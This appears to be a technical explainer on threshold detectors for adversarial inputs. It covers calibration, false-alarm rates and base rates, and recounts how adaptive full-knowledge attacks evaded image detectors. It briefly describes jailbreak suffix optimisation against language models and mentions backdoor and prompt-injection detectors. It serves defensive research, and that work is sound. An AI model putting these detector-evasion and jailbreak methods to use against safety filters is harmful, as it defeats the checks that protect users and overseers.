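# Detecting and cleaning adversarial inputs with thresholds, and how adaptive attackers evade the detectors

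## How a threshold detector works and how often it raises false alarms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Image classifiers and language models are both vulnerable to such attacks, and it has proved hard to train models that answer correctly despite them. Many defenders have therefore left the model unchanged and placed a filter in front of it. A threshold detector computes a number for each input and rejects the input if the number crosses a set value. A sanitiser changes every input before the model receives it, to try to destroy any attack it contains. Both filters also affect harmless inputs, and an attacker who knows about a filter can try to evade it.

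### Adversarial examples in images and prompts

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used datasets including MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their network reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST. Suppose an attacker wants the network to classify a handwritten 7 as a 3. The attacker makes small changes to the pixels' grey values until the network classifies the image as a 3, while a person still sees a 7.

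The last layer of the network produces one number for each of the ten digits, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the digit with the largest logit becomes the answer. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute a gradient, which gives for every pixel the rate at which some chosen quantity changes as the pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method, a quick and crude attack, moves every pixel once by the same small amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack takes many small steps to minimise

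$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x'),$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one, and $\ell$ a measure of how far the logit of the 3 lags behind the largest of the other logits. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

Researchers call the size of the change the distortion and measure it with one of three norms. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The norms can rank the same two alterations differently. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L0 distortion of 784, an L2 distortion of 2.8 and an L-infinity distortion of 0.1. Turning four black pixels white gives distortions of 4, 2 and 1, respectively.

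*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same kind on language models. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would refuse and appends a string of text, called a suffix, to make the model begin its reply with words like "Sure, here is how to". The attacker looks for a suffix that minimises the negative log-probability of that opening. A prompt that gets the model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak, and the wrong output is the compliance itself. Text is made of discrete units called tokens, so the attacker has to swap whole tokens, whereas an image attacker can change a pixel slightly, and a human reader can often see the suffix.

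### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector computes a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$ and rejects the input if $s(x)$ exceeds the threshold $\tau$. The score may be the input's distance from known harmless inputs, an estimate of how improbable the input is, or the amount the model's prediction changes when the defender perturbs the input. For some scores, low values are suspicious, so the detector rejects inputs that score below $\tau$ instead. A rejected input gets a refusal or a human check instead of the model's answer.

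A sanitiser alters every input without checking whether it is adversarial. One that Carlini and Wagner tested replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it, and the classifier then labels the blurred image. This filter has no threshold and raises no alarms, but every harmless image loses some detail, which can make the classifier less accurate. A defender can also combine the two methods by running the classifier on both the original and the cleaned copy and using the difference between the predictions as a score.

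Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that it rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it rejects. Raising $\tau$ never increases either rate, so neither means much alone. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. An uninformative score would trace the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the AUROC, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (ties aside). That area includes thresholds too low to use in practice, such as those at which the detector would reject half of all harmless inputs, so a detector with a high AUROC may still catch few attacks at a tolerable false-positive rate.

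Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector sorts correctly, can be misleading. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or useless. On a test set that is half attacks and half harmless inputs, a detector that catches 20% of attacks with no false alarms has 60% accuracy, but so does one that catches every attack and rejects 80% of harmless inputs. Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and preferably the whole curve of detection rate against false-positive rate.

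### Setting the threshold from clean data

Defenders seldom know in advance which attacks they will face, so many set the threshold using only harmless inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does this for VLMs, which are models that take both images and text, and gives the same reason. The defender chooses a target false-positive rate $\alpha$, say 2%, scores a set of clean images, and puts the threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, the value that only a fraction $\alpha$ of those scores exceeds. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) did the same in *Feature Squeezing* with a target of 5%.

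A small correction makes the rule hold on average for new inputs as well. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains this correction, which comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that sets thresholds with guaranteed error rates. The defender scores $n$ clean inputs that were not used to build the detector, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold. With 200 inputs and a 5% target, the threshold is the 191st score, which leaves nine scores above it. The 200 scores divide the number line into 201 gaps, and the score of a new clean input is equally likely to land in any of them. Ten gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, just under 5%, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

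The calculation uses no attacks, so it controls the false-alarm rate but not the share of attacks detected. In the same tutorial's example, a filter for toxic online comments with a 10% false-alarm target flagged 70% of the toxic ones. A score that was worse at separating toxic from harmless comments could have met the same target and flagged far fewer toxic ones.

The figure of 10/201 is also an average over all the sets of 200 inputs that the defender might have drawn, whereas a real defender has one set and must live with it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give the distribution of the true false-positive rate across such sets. For continuous scores it is a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1:

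$$\text{true false-positive rate} \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

With $n = 200$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution, with 95% of its probability between about 2.4% and 8.4%. If forty defenders each calibrated the same detector to 5% on their own 200 inputs, on average one would have a true rate above 8.4% and one below 2.4%. The variance formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$, gives a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, which is consistent with this range.

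Published false alarm rates vary in much the same way, and the finite test sets add some further noise. Xu and colleagues aimed for a 5% rate and measured 8.33% on held-out ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues calibrated several detectors to 5% on 200 prompts, then measured rates between 3% and 9%. When detectors are calibrated on so few inputs, a difference of two or three points is weak evidence that one of them really flags harmless users less often.

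Adding clean data narrows the range slowly. The tutorial's rule of thumb is about 1,000 inputs, which gives a range of roughly 3.7% to 6.4% for a 5% target. Lower targets need more inputs because the relative spread depends on $n\alpha$, roughly the number of clean scores above the threshold. Bates and colleagues note that with a 1% target and 1,600 inputs, a true rate above 1.5% is still quite possible.

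### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

All these ranges assume that live harmless inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. *SpecGuard* (2026), for example, detects backdoors in language models, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. Its score is an acceptance rate that drops when the trigger is present. On harmless prompts, the average rate ranged from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for school mathematics problems, so a threshold set just below the usual range for the mathematics problems would probably reject many requests for summaries. The score could still separate triggered prompts from harmless ones, even where that threshold did not fit, because triggered prompts had a much lower average than any harmless group and the AUROC was 0.874 even on the summaries.

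Harmless prompts that contain alarming words also cause false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods to look out for them. When they tested detectors on prompts of this kind instead of ordinary ones, one detector's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 32%, though the rates of several others hardly changed.

A small change in the mix of traffic can raise the false-positive rate well above its target. Suppose that a tenth of live inputs belong to a new harmless kind that the detector always rejects. The overall false-positive rate then rises from 5% to 14.5%. An overall rate that stays on target can also hide large differences between groups. If a detector rejects half the harmless inputs from a group that makes up a tenth of the traffic, and none from anyone else, its false-positive rate is exactly 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to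 Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests a separate threshold for each group. That works if the defender can tell which group an input belongs to when it arrives and has enough clean data for each group. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), which proposes an image detector, pools cropped, mirrored and noisy images in one calibration set to represent the harmless inputs expected in use.

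### How rare attacks make most alarms false

Even a detector that meets its target exactly may be unusable, because attacks are usually rare. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 98% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate will catch 98 of them. It will also reject 5% of the other 999,900 inputs, which is about 50,000 false alarms, or about 510 for every attack caught.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are attacks |
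|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 98 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 98 | about 100 | 49% |

Accuracy is the worst measure here, because the detector in the first row classifies 95% of the million inputs correctly, while one that never rejects anything would classify 99.99% correctly.

Test sets tend to hide this problem. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested with equal numbers of attacks and harmless inputs. In that mixture, if a detector catches 98% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless inputs, 95% of its alarms are genuine. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in text a model will process), points out that at a fixed threshold the miss rate and the false-positive rate do not depend on how common attacks are, but the risk in deployment does. A reader can therefore apply the two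 rates from a balanced test to a deployment with the same kind of inputs, but must recalculate the number of alarms for the proportion of attacks there.

Raising the threshold to lower the false-positive rate also lets more attacks through, so the table, which holds detection at 98%, overstates the detector's performance at low false-positive rates. On MNIST, the detector of Xu and colleagues caught 98% of successful attacks at a false-positive rate of about 4%, and 79% at a rate of 0.4%. A rate of 0.1% is also hard to calibrate. The conformal formula gives no usable threshold with fewer than 999 clean inputs. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest clean score, and the true rate may lie anywhere from almost zero to about 0.37%, which would be 3,700 false alarms on a million inputs. Calibrating a 0.1% rate with the same relative precision that 200 clean inputs give at 5% takes about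 10,000 clean inputs.

### What the attacker knows, and the joint success rate

Good clean data can give an accurate estimate of the false-positive rate, but the detection rate depends on the attacker, and most of all on what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner, following earlier work by Biggio and colleagues, distinguish three cases of attacker knowledge.

In an unaware attack, the attacker works against the model alone and has no idea that a detector is present. This is the easiest test, and a detector that fails it needs no further testing. A full-knowledge attacker has the model, the detector and all their parameters, and can run an adaptive attack, one that aims to fool the model and pass the detector at once. Zhang and colleagues write the quantity that such an attacker minimises as

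$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}},$$

where the first term falls as the model comes closer to the wrong output, the second falls as the input looks more harmless to the detector, and $\lambda$ sets the weight between them.

A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters. Such an attacker usually trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute with full knowledge, and tries the result on the real system, where it often works. Carlini and Wagner run this test only when the unaware attack has failed and the full-knowledge attack has succeeded. If the unaware attack works, a limited-knowledge attacker can use it, and if the full-knowledge attack fails, an attack with less knowledge will fail too.

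An adaptive attack succeeds only if the altered image both fools the classifier and passes the detector, so neither the attack's success rate against the model nor the detection rate is enough to evaluate it. The joint success rate is the share of attempts that do both. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the attack success rate times one minus the detection rate. In general, this product is correct only if the detection rate is measured on the attempts that fooled the model.

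Using a single detection rate for all attempts can greatly overstate or understate the joint success rate, which is the share of attempts that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Xu and colleagues' detector rejected 84.53% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier but only 22.22% of those that had failed. Suppose that half of all attempts fool the classifier. The joint success rate is then half of 15.47%, or 7.7%. Pooling all the attempts gives a detection rate of 53.4% and a joint success rate of half of 46.6%, or 23.3%, which is three times the true figure. Pooling can also make the joint success rate look too low. If 50 attempts out of 100 fool the classifier and pass the detector, and the detector rejects the 50 failures, the joint success rate is 50%, but the pooled calculation gives 25%. The two methods agree only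 when the detector rejects successful and failed attempts at the same rate.

Counting the attempts that achieved both aims avoids the difficulty. For images, the count also needs a stated limit on distortion. Xu and colleagues observe that an attacker who may change the pixels without limit can always force a misclassification, often with an image no person would recognise.

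## Ten image detectors and the attacks of 2017 that defeated them

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors proposed by other researchers in seven papers over the previous year. Three of the detectors were neural networks trained to recognise attacks, and three used principal component analysis, a way of splitting images into components. Two compared inputs statistically with natural images. The last two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the detectors because their developers had not released the code. They first ran a strong attack that ignored the detector, and six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed. They then designed an attack against each detector and found that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector could evade all ten.

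### The basic attack

The optimisation attack from the previous section minimises the squared L2 distortion plus $c$ times a loss $\ell$. For a wrong class $t$ that the attacker picks in advance, the loss is

$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the network's logit for class $i$. The difference inside $\ell$ is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target. If the logit for 7 is 12 and the logit for 3 is 4, an attacker who wants a 3 starts with a loss of 8. The loss reaches zero when the two classes tie.

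The constant $\kappa$, called the confidence, sets how far the attack continues past the tie between the target class and the runner-up. With $\kappa=0$ the loss stops falling at the tie, so the network only just assigns the target class. With $\kappa=10$ the loss keeps falling until the target leads by 10, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up after the softmax function. High-confidence examples usually need more distortion, but they get past some detectors that catch low-confidence ones.

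The attacker finds $c$ by binary search. If $c$ is too small, the optimization stays close to the original image and never changes the label. When $c$ is too large, distance carries too little weight and the image is distorted more than necessary. The formula uses logits because a single value of $c$ can balance the two terms only if $\ell$ changes at a fairly steady rate. Probabilities would vary by several orders of magnitude during the optimization. In the example above, the probability of a 3 starts at about 0.0003.

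The attack needed a mean L2 distortion of 2.05 on an unprotected MNIST network, about the same as turning four black pixels white. Most of the MNIST results below are comparisons with that figure.

### Kernel density estimation

Feinman and colleagues proposed a detector that measures how typical an image is of the class the network has assigned to it. The measurement uses the output of the network's last hidden layer, written $F^{n-1}(x)$, because later layers respond to the content of an image more than to individual pixels. If the network labels $x$ as class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images with that label, the score is

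$$\mathrm{KDE}(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|F^{n-1}(x)-F^{n-1}(s)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

The published paper omits the minus sign in the exponent, but without it distant images would count the most. A training image at distance $\sigma$ contributes 0.37 to the sum, and one at distance $3\sigma$ contributes about 0.0001, so the score is high when many training images of the same class lie within a distance of about $\sigma$. The detector rejects $x$ if the score falls below a threshold $\tau$.

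The detector caught attacks made without knowledge of it on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner compared each CIFAR-10 image with its adversarial version and found that the adversarial version scored higher 80% of the time. A defender who raised the threshold to catch more adversarial images would tend to reject their originals first.

On MNIST the attacker had to work harder. Carlini and Wagner added a second loss, so that the attacker minimises

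$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell(x')+\ell_2(x')\big),\qquad \ell_2(x')=\max\big(-\log \mathrm{KDE}(x')-\epsilon,\;0\big).$$

The logarithm keeps the penalty on a manageable scale, since the density can change by many orders of magnitude. The attack sets $\epsilon$ to the median of $-\log\mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images, so the penalty disappears once the altered image scores as more typical than half of the training set. To reject such an image, a defender would also have to reject about half of all harmless images.

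The attack runs in two phases. The attacker first solves the original problem without the penalty, which produces an image $\hat{x}$ that fools the classifier but usually not the detector. The attacker then starts from $\hat{x}$ and applies gradient descent to the full formula. Using two phases allows separate values of $c$ for fooling the classifier and passing the detector. To save time, Carlini and Wagner computed the density from a random sample of 100 training images, less than 5% of the total. The attack worked, but mean distortion rose from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the changes.

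The detector made attacks on MNIST harder but did not stop them. Carlini and Wagner point out that it is essentially a nearest-neighbour classifier run on a network's features, and that closely related classifiers were already known to resist attacks on MNIST.

### Dropout uncertainty

Feinman and colleagues' second detector uses dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen neurons. The defender runs the same image through the network $L$ times, with different neurons missing each time, and measures how much the predicted probabilities vary:

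$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\|F_r(x)\|_2^2-\left\|\frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $F_r(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities on run $r$, and $U(x)$ is the sum of the variances of its entries. If every run gives the same probabilities, $U(x)$ is zero. The idea is that a natural image should keep its label whichever neurons are missing, while an adversarial example may depend on particular neurons. The detector rejects images with $U(x)>\tau$.

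With 30 runs and a threshold of 0.02, the detector caught 96% of weak attacks on MNIST at a false-positive rate below 1%. The weak attacks were the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels at a time. The detector caught 75% of optimisation attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when those attacks were not designed to evade it.

For their first adaptive attack, Carlini and Wagner turned the detector into an extra class. They gave this class the logit

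$$\big(1+U(x)-\tau\big)\cdot\max_i Z(x)_i .$$

As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the extra class has the largest logit exactly when $U(x)$ exceeds the threshold. An attacker who makes the target class's logit the largest of all therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. In practice the attack worked poorly, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

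The trouble lay in the scale of the loss. The defender computes $U(x)$ from probabilities, so it varies over several orders of magnitude, and no value of $c$ suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner then dropped $U(x)$ from the attack altogether. They sampled $K$ copies of the network, each with a fixed set of missing neurons, and minimised the average of the ordinary losses:

$$\ell'(x')=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x').$$

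If all $K$ copies assign the target class, a new copy will very probably assign it too, and the variance the detector measures will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The detector was the same in both attempts. A researcher who stopped after the first would have reported that it withstood most full-knowledge attacks, when those attacks failed only because the attacker's loss function was flawed. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence of security unless the researcher can explain why a better loss function would also fail.

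Dropout did force attackers to distort images more. Mean distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what people can notice. On CIFAR-10 it grew about fivefold, to 1.1, though people still could not see the change. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken, and they thought randomisation was the most promising direction for later work.

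### Principal components and the edges of the digits

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, called components, and ranks them by how much of the variation they carry. Any image is then a weighted sum of components, and the late ones carry very little of the variation. Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that adversarial examples have more weight on the late components than natural images do, and proposed using this difference to detect attacks.

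Carlini and Wagner reproduced the effect on MNIST and looked for its cause. Each MNIST digit is centred on a larger grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always black. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these border pixels and together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set. An ordinary attack brightens some border pixels slightly, which produces a detectable change in components that are otherwise near zero. CIFAR-10 photographs have no black border, and on them clean and adversarial images showed no detectable difference. Even on MNIST, an attacker can evade the detector by changing only the early components.

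Bhagoji and colleagues proposed a related defense that feeds the classifier only the first few components, so that the attacker cannot use the rest. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks that kept between 9 and 784 components. The hardest to attack kept 25, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the network that kept all 784. This comparison overstates the benefit, because these were simple fully connected networks. Almost any standard convolutional network, even undefended, was more accurate and harder to attack than the best of them. When Carlini and Wagner combined the reduction with a convolutional network, it made no difference to robustness.

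Li and colleagues applied the analysis to the network's hidden layers instead of the pixels. They used a chain of simple classifiers, one per layer, and accepted an image only if every classifier accepted it. False alarms accumulate along such a chain, so each classifier must produce very few. In Li and colleagues' own test, against an older attack, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. Against the optimisation attack, it caught 62% on MNIST while rejecting 37% of harmless images, and the whole chain rejected 92% of harmless images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

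The most general statistical method among the ten also failed. Grosse and colleagues had proposed testing whether two sets of images come from the same distribution, which gives the defender far more data than a single input. The test could not tell 100 adversarial MNIST images from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

### Detectors trained on attacks

A defender can also generate adversarial examples and train a network to recognise them. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for attacks, while Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to label each input as adversarial or not. Carlini and Wagner trained both detectors on examples from the optimisation attack. On MNIST, the detectors caught 98.5% and 98%, respectively, of new attacks made without knowledge of the detector. On CIFAR-10, they caught 70% of attacks only when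 they also rejected 40% of harmless images.

Adaptive attacks defeated both detectors despite their high MNIST figures. Grosse and colleagues' detector is part of the classifier, so the attacker can run the ordinary optimisation attack on the combined network. This attack succeeded every time, with a mean distortion of 2.26. For Gong and colleagues' detector, Carlini and Wagner used the extra-class construction that had failed against dropout, but replaced $U(x)-\tau$ with the detector's logit. The logit changes steadily enough for the search to work, and this attack also succeeded every time, with a distortion of 2.31.

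Metzen and colleagues gave their detector the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, which they expected to be more informative than the image itself. The detector caught 99% of weak attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner then trained it against the optimisation attack, but their best version caught only 81% of examples and rejected 28% of harmless images, even though the attacker was unaware of the detector. An adaptive attack evaded it completely. This raised the mean distortion from 0.169 to 0.227, but the altered images still looked identical to the originals.

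Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to test on the strongest known attack because of the gap between 99% and 81%. The 28% shows why they also want detection rates stated at a 1% false-positive rate. They advise against testing only on MNIST, since kernel density estimation and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector both worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks without the detector's parameters

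Defenders may hope to keep their detector secret, so Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers with limited knowledge. For Grosse and colleagues' method, they split the MNIST training set in half, trained a protected network on each half, and gave the attacker full access to only one network. Attacks on that network also fooled the other 98% of the time, at a mean distortion of 5.3. The same experiment on unprotected networks gave a 98% success rate at a distortion of 5.1. Not knowing the defender's parameters therefore increased the distortion the attacker needed far more than the detector did, and a defender gets that benefit even without a detector.

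Low-confidence examples made for one copy of Metzen and colleagues' detector evaded a second copy 84% of the time. High-confidence examples evaded it 98% of the time but had 28% more distortion. The attacker defeated kernel density estimation with no extra distortion by building a substitute score from the 5% of training images that the defender had not used.

Of the full-knowledge examples made to evade the dropout detector, 90% also fooled a network trained on different data. Raising the distortion from 3.68 to 4.23 increased this to 98%. The examples transfer because the attack makes them fool many randomly thinned copies of one network, so they are likely to fool a different network too.

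### Local intrinsic dimensionality

In 2018 two groups proposed scores meant to describe adversarial examples better than density does. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, start by observing that the surroundings of two points can be equally dense but have very different shapes. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours and the same kernel density, but the neighbours of one lie along a narrow band while those of the other spread out in all directions.

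Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, measures this difference by how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a plane evenly, doubling the radius around one of them takes in four times as many neighbours, and in three-dimensional space it takes in eight times as many. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The LID of $x$ is

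$$\mathrm{LID}=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

which equals $m$ when $F(r)$ is proportional to $r^m$. In practice the defender estimates it from the distances $r_1(x)\le\dots\le r_k(x)$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\big(r_k(x)/r_i(x)\big)}.$$

The estimate is 1.4 if the ratios $r_i/r_k$ have a geometric mean of 0.5, and 9.5 if the mean is 0.9, so that the neighbours are about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expect high values for adversarial examples because natural images lie close to a surface of fairly low dimension. An attack can change every pixel, so it tends to push the image off that surface, to a place where its neighbours come from several different surfaces.

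Ma and colleagues' detector computes an estimate at every layer of the network, using batches of 100 normal images and, for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 20 neighbours. A logistic regression then combines the estimates into one score. They trained it on normal images, adversarial images and images with random noise of the same size as the attack. They labelled the noisy images as harmless so that the detector would not flag every change. Against the low-confidence optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 98.9%, compared with 93.8% for density and dropout uncertainty combined.

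Ma and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, adding a penalty for high LID to the optimisation attack's loss. The attack failed on all 1,000 images when the detector used every layer, and failed 95.7% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset, when the detector used only the layer before the softmax. They concluded that including LID in the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

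Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, treat such failures as a sign that the attack needs improving. An attacker with no limit on distortion should always succeed, since they could turn the image into a natural picture of the target class. If the search still fails, it has got stuck. In this case the gradient is misleading because it only shows how to change the distances to the current nearest neighbours. As the image changes, other training images become the nearest, and the earlier steps no longer help.

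Athalye and colleagues defeated LID without a better search, by raising the confidence of the ordinary attack and ignoring the detector. With no pixel changed by more than 0.015, they cut the classifier's accuracy to 2%. The detector flagged 3% of the adversarial images and 2% of the clean ones, so it was almost useless against the attack. They add that Ma and colleagues meant LID as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

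The detector in that test was trained on low-confidence examples, so better training might fix the problem. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) trained some detectors on the same attack and confidence level they would be tested on. They trained others on a mixture of all five confidence levels, as a defender who cannot predict the attacker's choice might do. The figures below are for the unaware optimisation attack on CIFAR-10.

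| Confidence $\kappa$ | AUROC, same confidence in training | Detection rate, same confidence | Detection rate, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 41.7% |

Even a defender who knew the exact setting would miss more than half of the attacks at $\kappa=20$ and above. With mixed training, the good result at $\kappa=0$ was lost and the other results improved by almost nothing. The AUROC stays above 80% throughout, which makes the detector look better than it is. Lu and colleagues do not state the false-positive rate for these detection rates, so the detection rates are hard to compare with results from other papers.

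Lu and colleagues found that detection was also weak against the elastic-net attack, which adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the distance term. At $\kappa=0$, a detector trained on one version of this attack caught only 43% of its examples on CIFAR-10. They then made elastic-net examples on a different network, as a limited-knowledge attacker would. On MNIST at $\kappa=40$, the detector rejected 31% of these examples and another 1% passed but were classified correctly, so the attack fooled both the detector and the classifier 68% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it fooled both only 19% of the time, mostly because the target network still classified the majority of the altered images correctly.

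### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, returned to a simpler idea, the distance from an input to the centre of the nearest class. They take the features $f(x)$ from a layer of the network, compute the mean $\hat\mu_c$ for each class $c$, and estimate one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is

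$$M(x)=\max_c\;-\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big),$$

and low values are suspicious. The inverse covariance measures each direction against the normal variation in that direction. Suppose that features usually vary by 10 units in one direction and by 1 in another, independently. A shift of 5 units adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. Ordinary Euclidean distance would treat the two shifts alike.

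The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Lee and colleagues support this with a known result. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic term $f(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ is the same for every class and cancels when one computes class probabilities, so the probabilities have exactly the form of a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier's features need not be Gaussian, since features with other distributions can produce the same probabilities. The experiments by Lee and colleagues are better support. Assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own softmax layer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a 101-layer network, it was 73.5% accurate, compared with 75.7% for the softmax layer.

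Two additions improve the detector. The defender first changes the input slightly in the direction that raises its score, which tends to separate normal from abnormal inputs. The defender then computes scores at several layers and combines them with a logistic regression trained on normal, noisy and adversarial images.

Against the optimisation attack on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet network, the detector's AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 82.2% for LID. It still reached 93.9% when trained only on the fast gradient sign method. In their introduction, Lee and colleagues give almost the same figures, 95.8% and 82.9%, as detection rates at a 5% false-positive rate, but their results table lists them as AUROC, which is a much weaker guide to practical use. LID had scored 98.9% on this dataset in Ma and colleagues' tests with a different network, so the ranking of the two detectors may depend heavily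 on the set-up.

*ML-LOO*, a 2019 paper that proposes a rival detector, repeated the confidence test and included Mahalanobis distance. It drew each attack's confidence at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29, and trained every detector on 1,000 such examples. None of Mahalanobis distance, LID, or the combination of density with dropout detected the mixed-confidence attacks effectively. The developers of a rival detector have an interest in that result, but it agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for LID.

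Lee and colleagues ran an unusual full-knowledge test of their own. They generated images by minimising the Mahalanobis distance to a target class, without requiring the images to resemble natural ones. The images looked like random noise and the classifier assigned them to the target class, but the detector still distinguished them from real CIFAR-10 images better than the other detectors they tried. They concluded that the method was robust to such attacks. However, the test does not cover an attacker who starts from a real photograph and changes it slightly, which is probably easier because the photograph's features already resemble those of normal images.

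Later papers report successful adaptive attacks on the Mahalanobis detector. *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection* (2020) cites earlier work in which a full-knowledge attacker defeated it. Researchers still use the detector as a baseline, as in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026). In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of medical images, the detector did well against typical attacks but gave more false positives than the study's own method.

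*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) shows how easily gradient descent can lower the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker changes a CIFAR-10 image by at least a set amount while keeping the network's original label, which reverses the usual aim. When the attacker ignored the detector, Mahalanobis distance caught every example. Adding the distance to the attacker's loss cut detection to 0% over a wide range of weights $\lambda$. A second detector, fitted to separate data that the attacker never used, also caught nothing, so a limited-knowledge attacker would have done just as well. The L2 distortion was about 12, far more than ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10 need, so the experiment does not show how small a change could both fool the classifier and pass the detector.

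## Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, a detector by Xu and colleagues, compares two predictions instead of measuring how typical an image is. The defender simplifies the image, runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified copy, and rejects the image if the predictions differ too much. The idea is that images contain much more detail than a classifier needs, so removing some of it should disrupt an attack that depends on fine changes to the pixels without changing the label of a harmless image.

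### How the detector works

Xu and colleagues call each simplification a squeezer. One kind reduces the colour depth. For pixel values $v$ between 0 and 1, reducing the depth to $i$ bits replaces each value with

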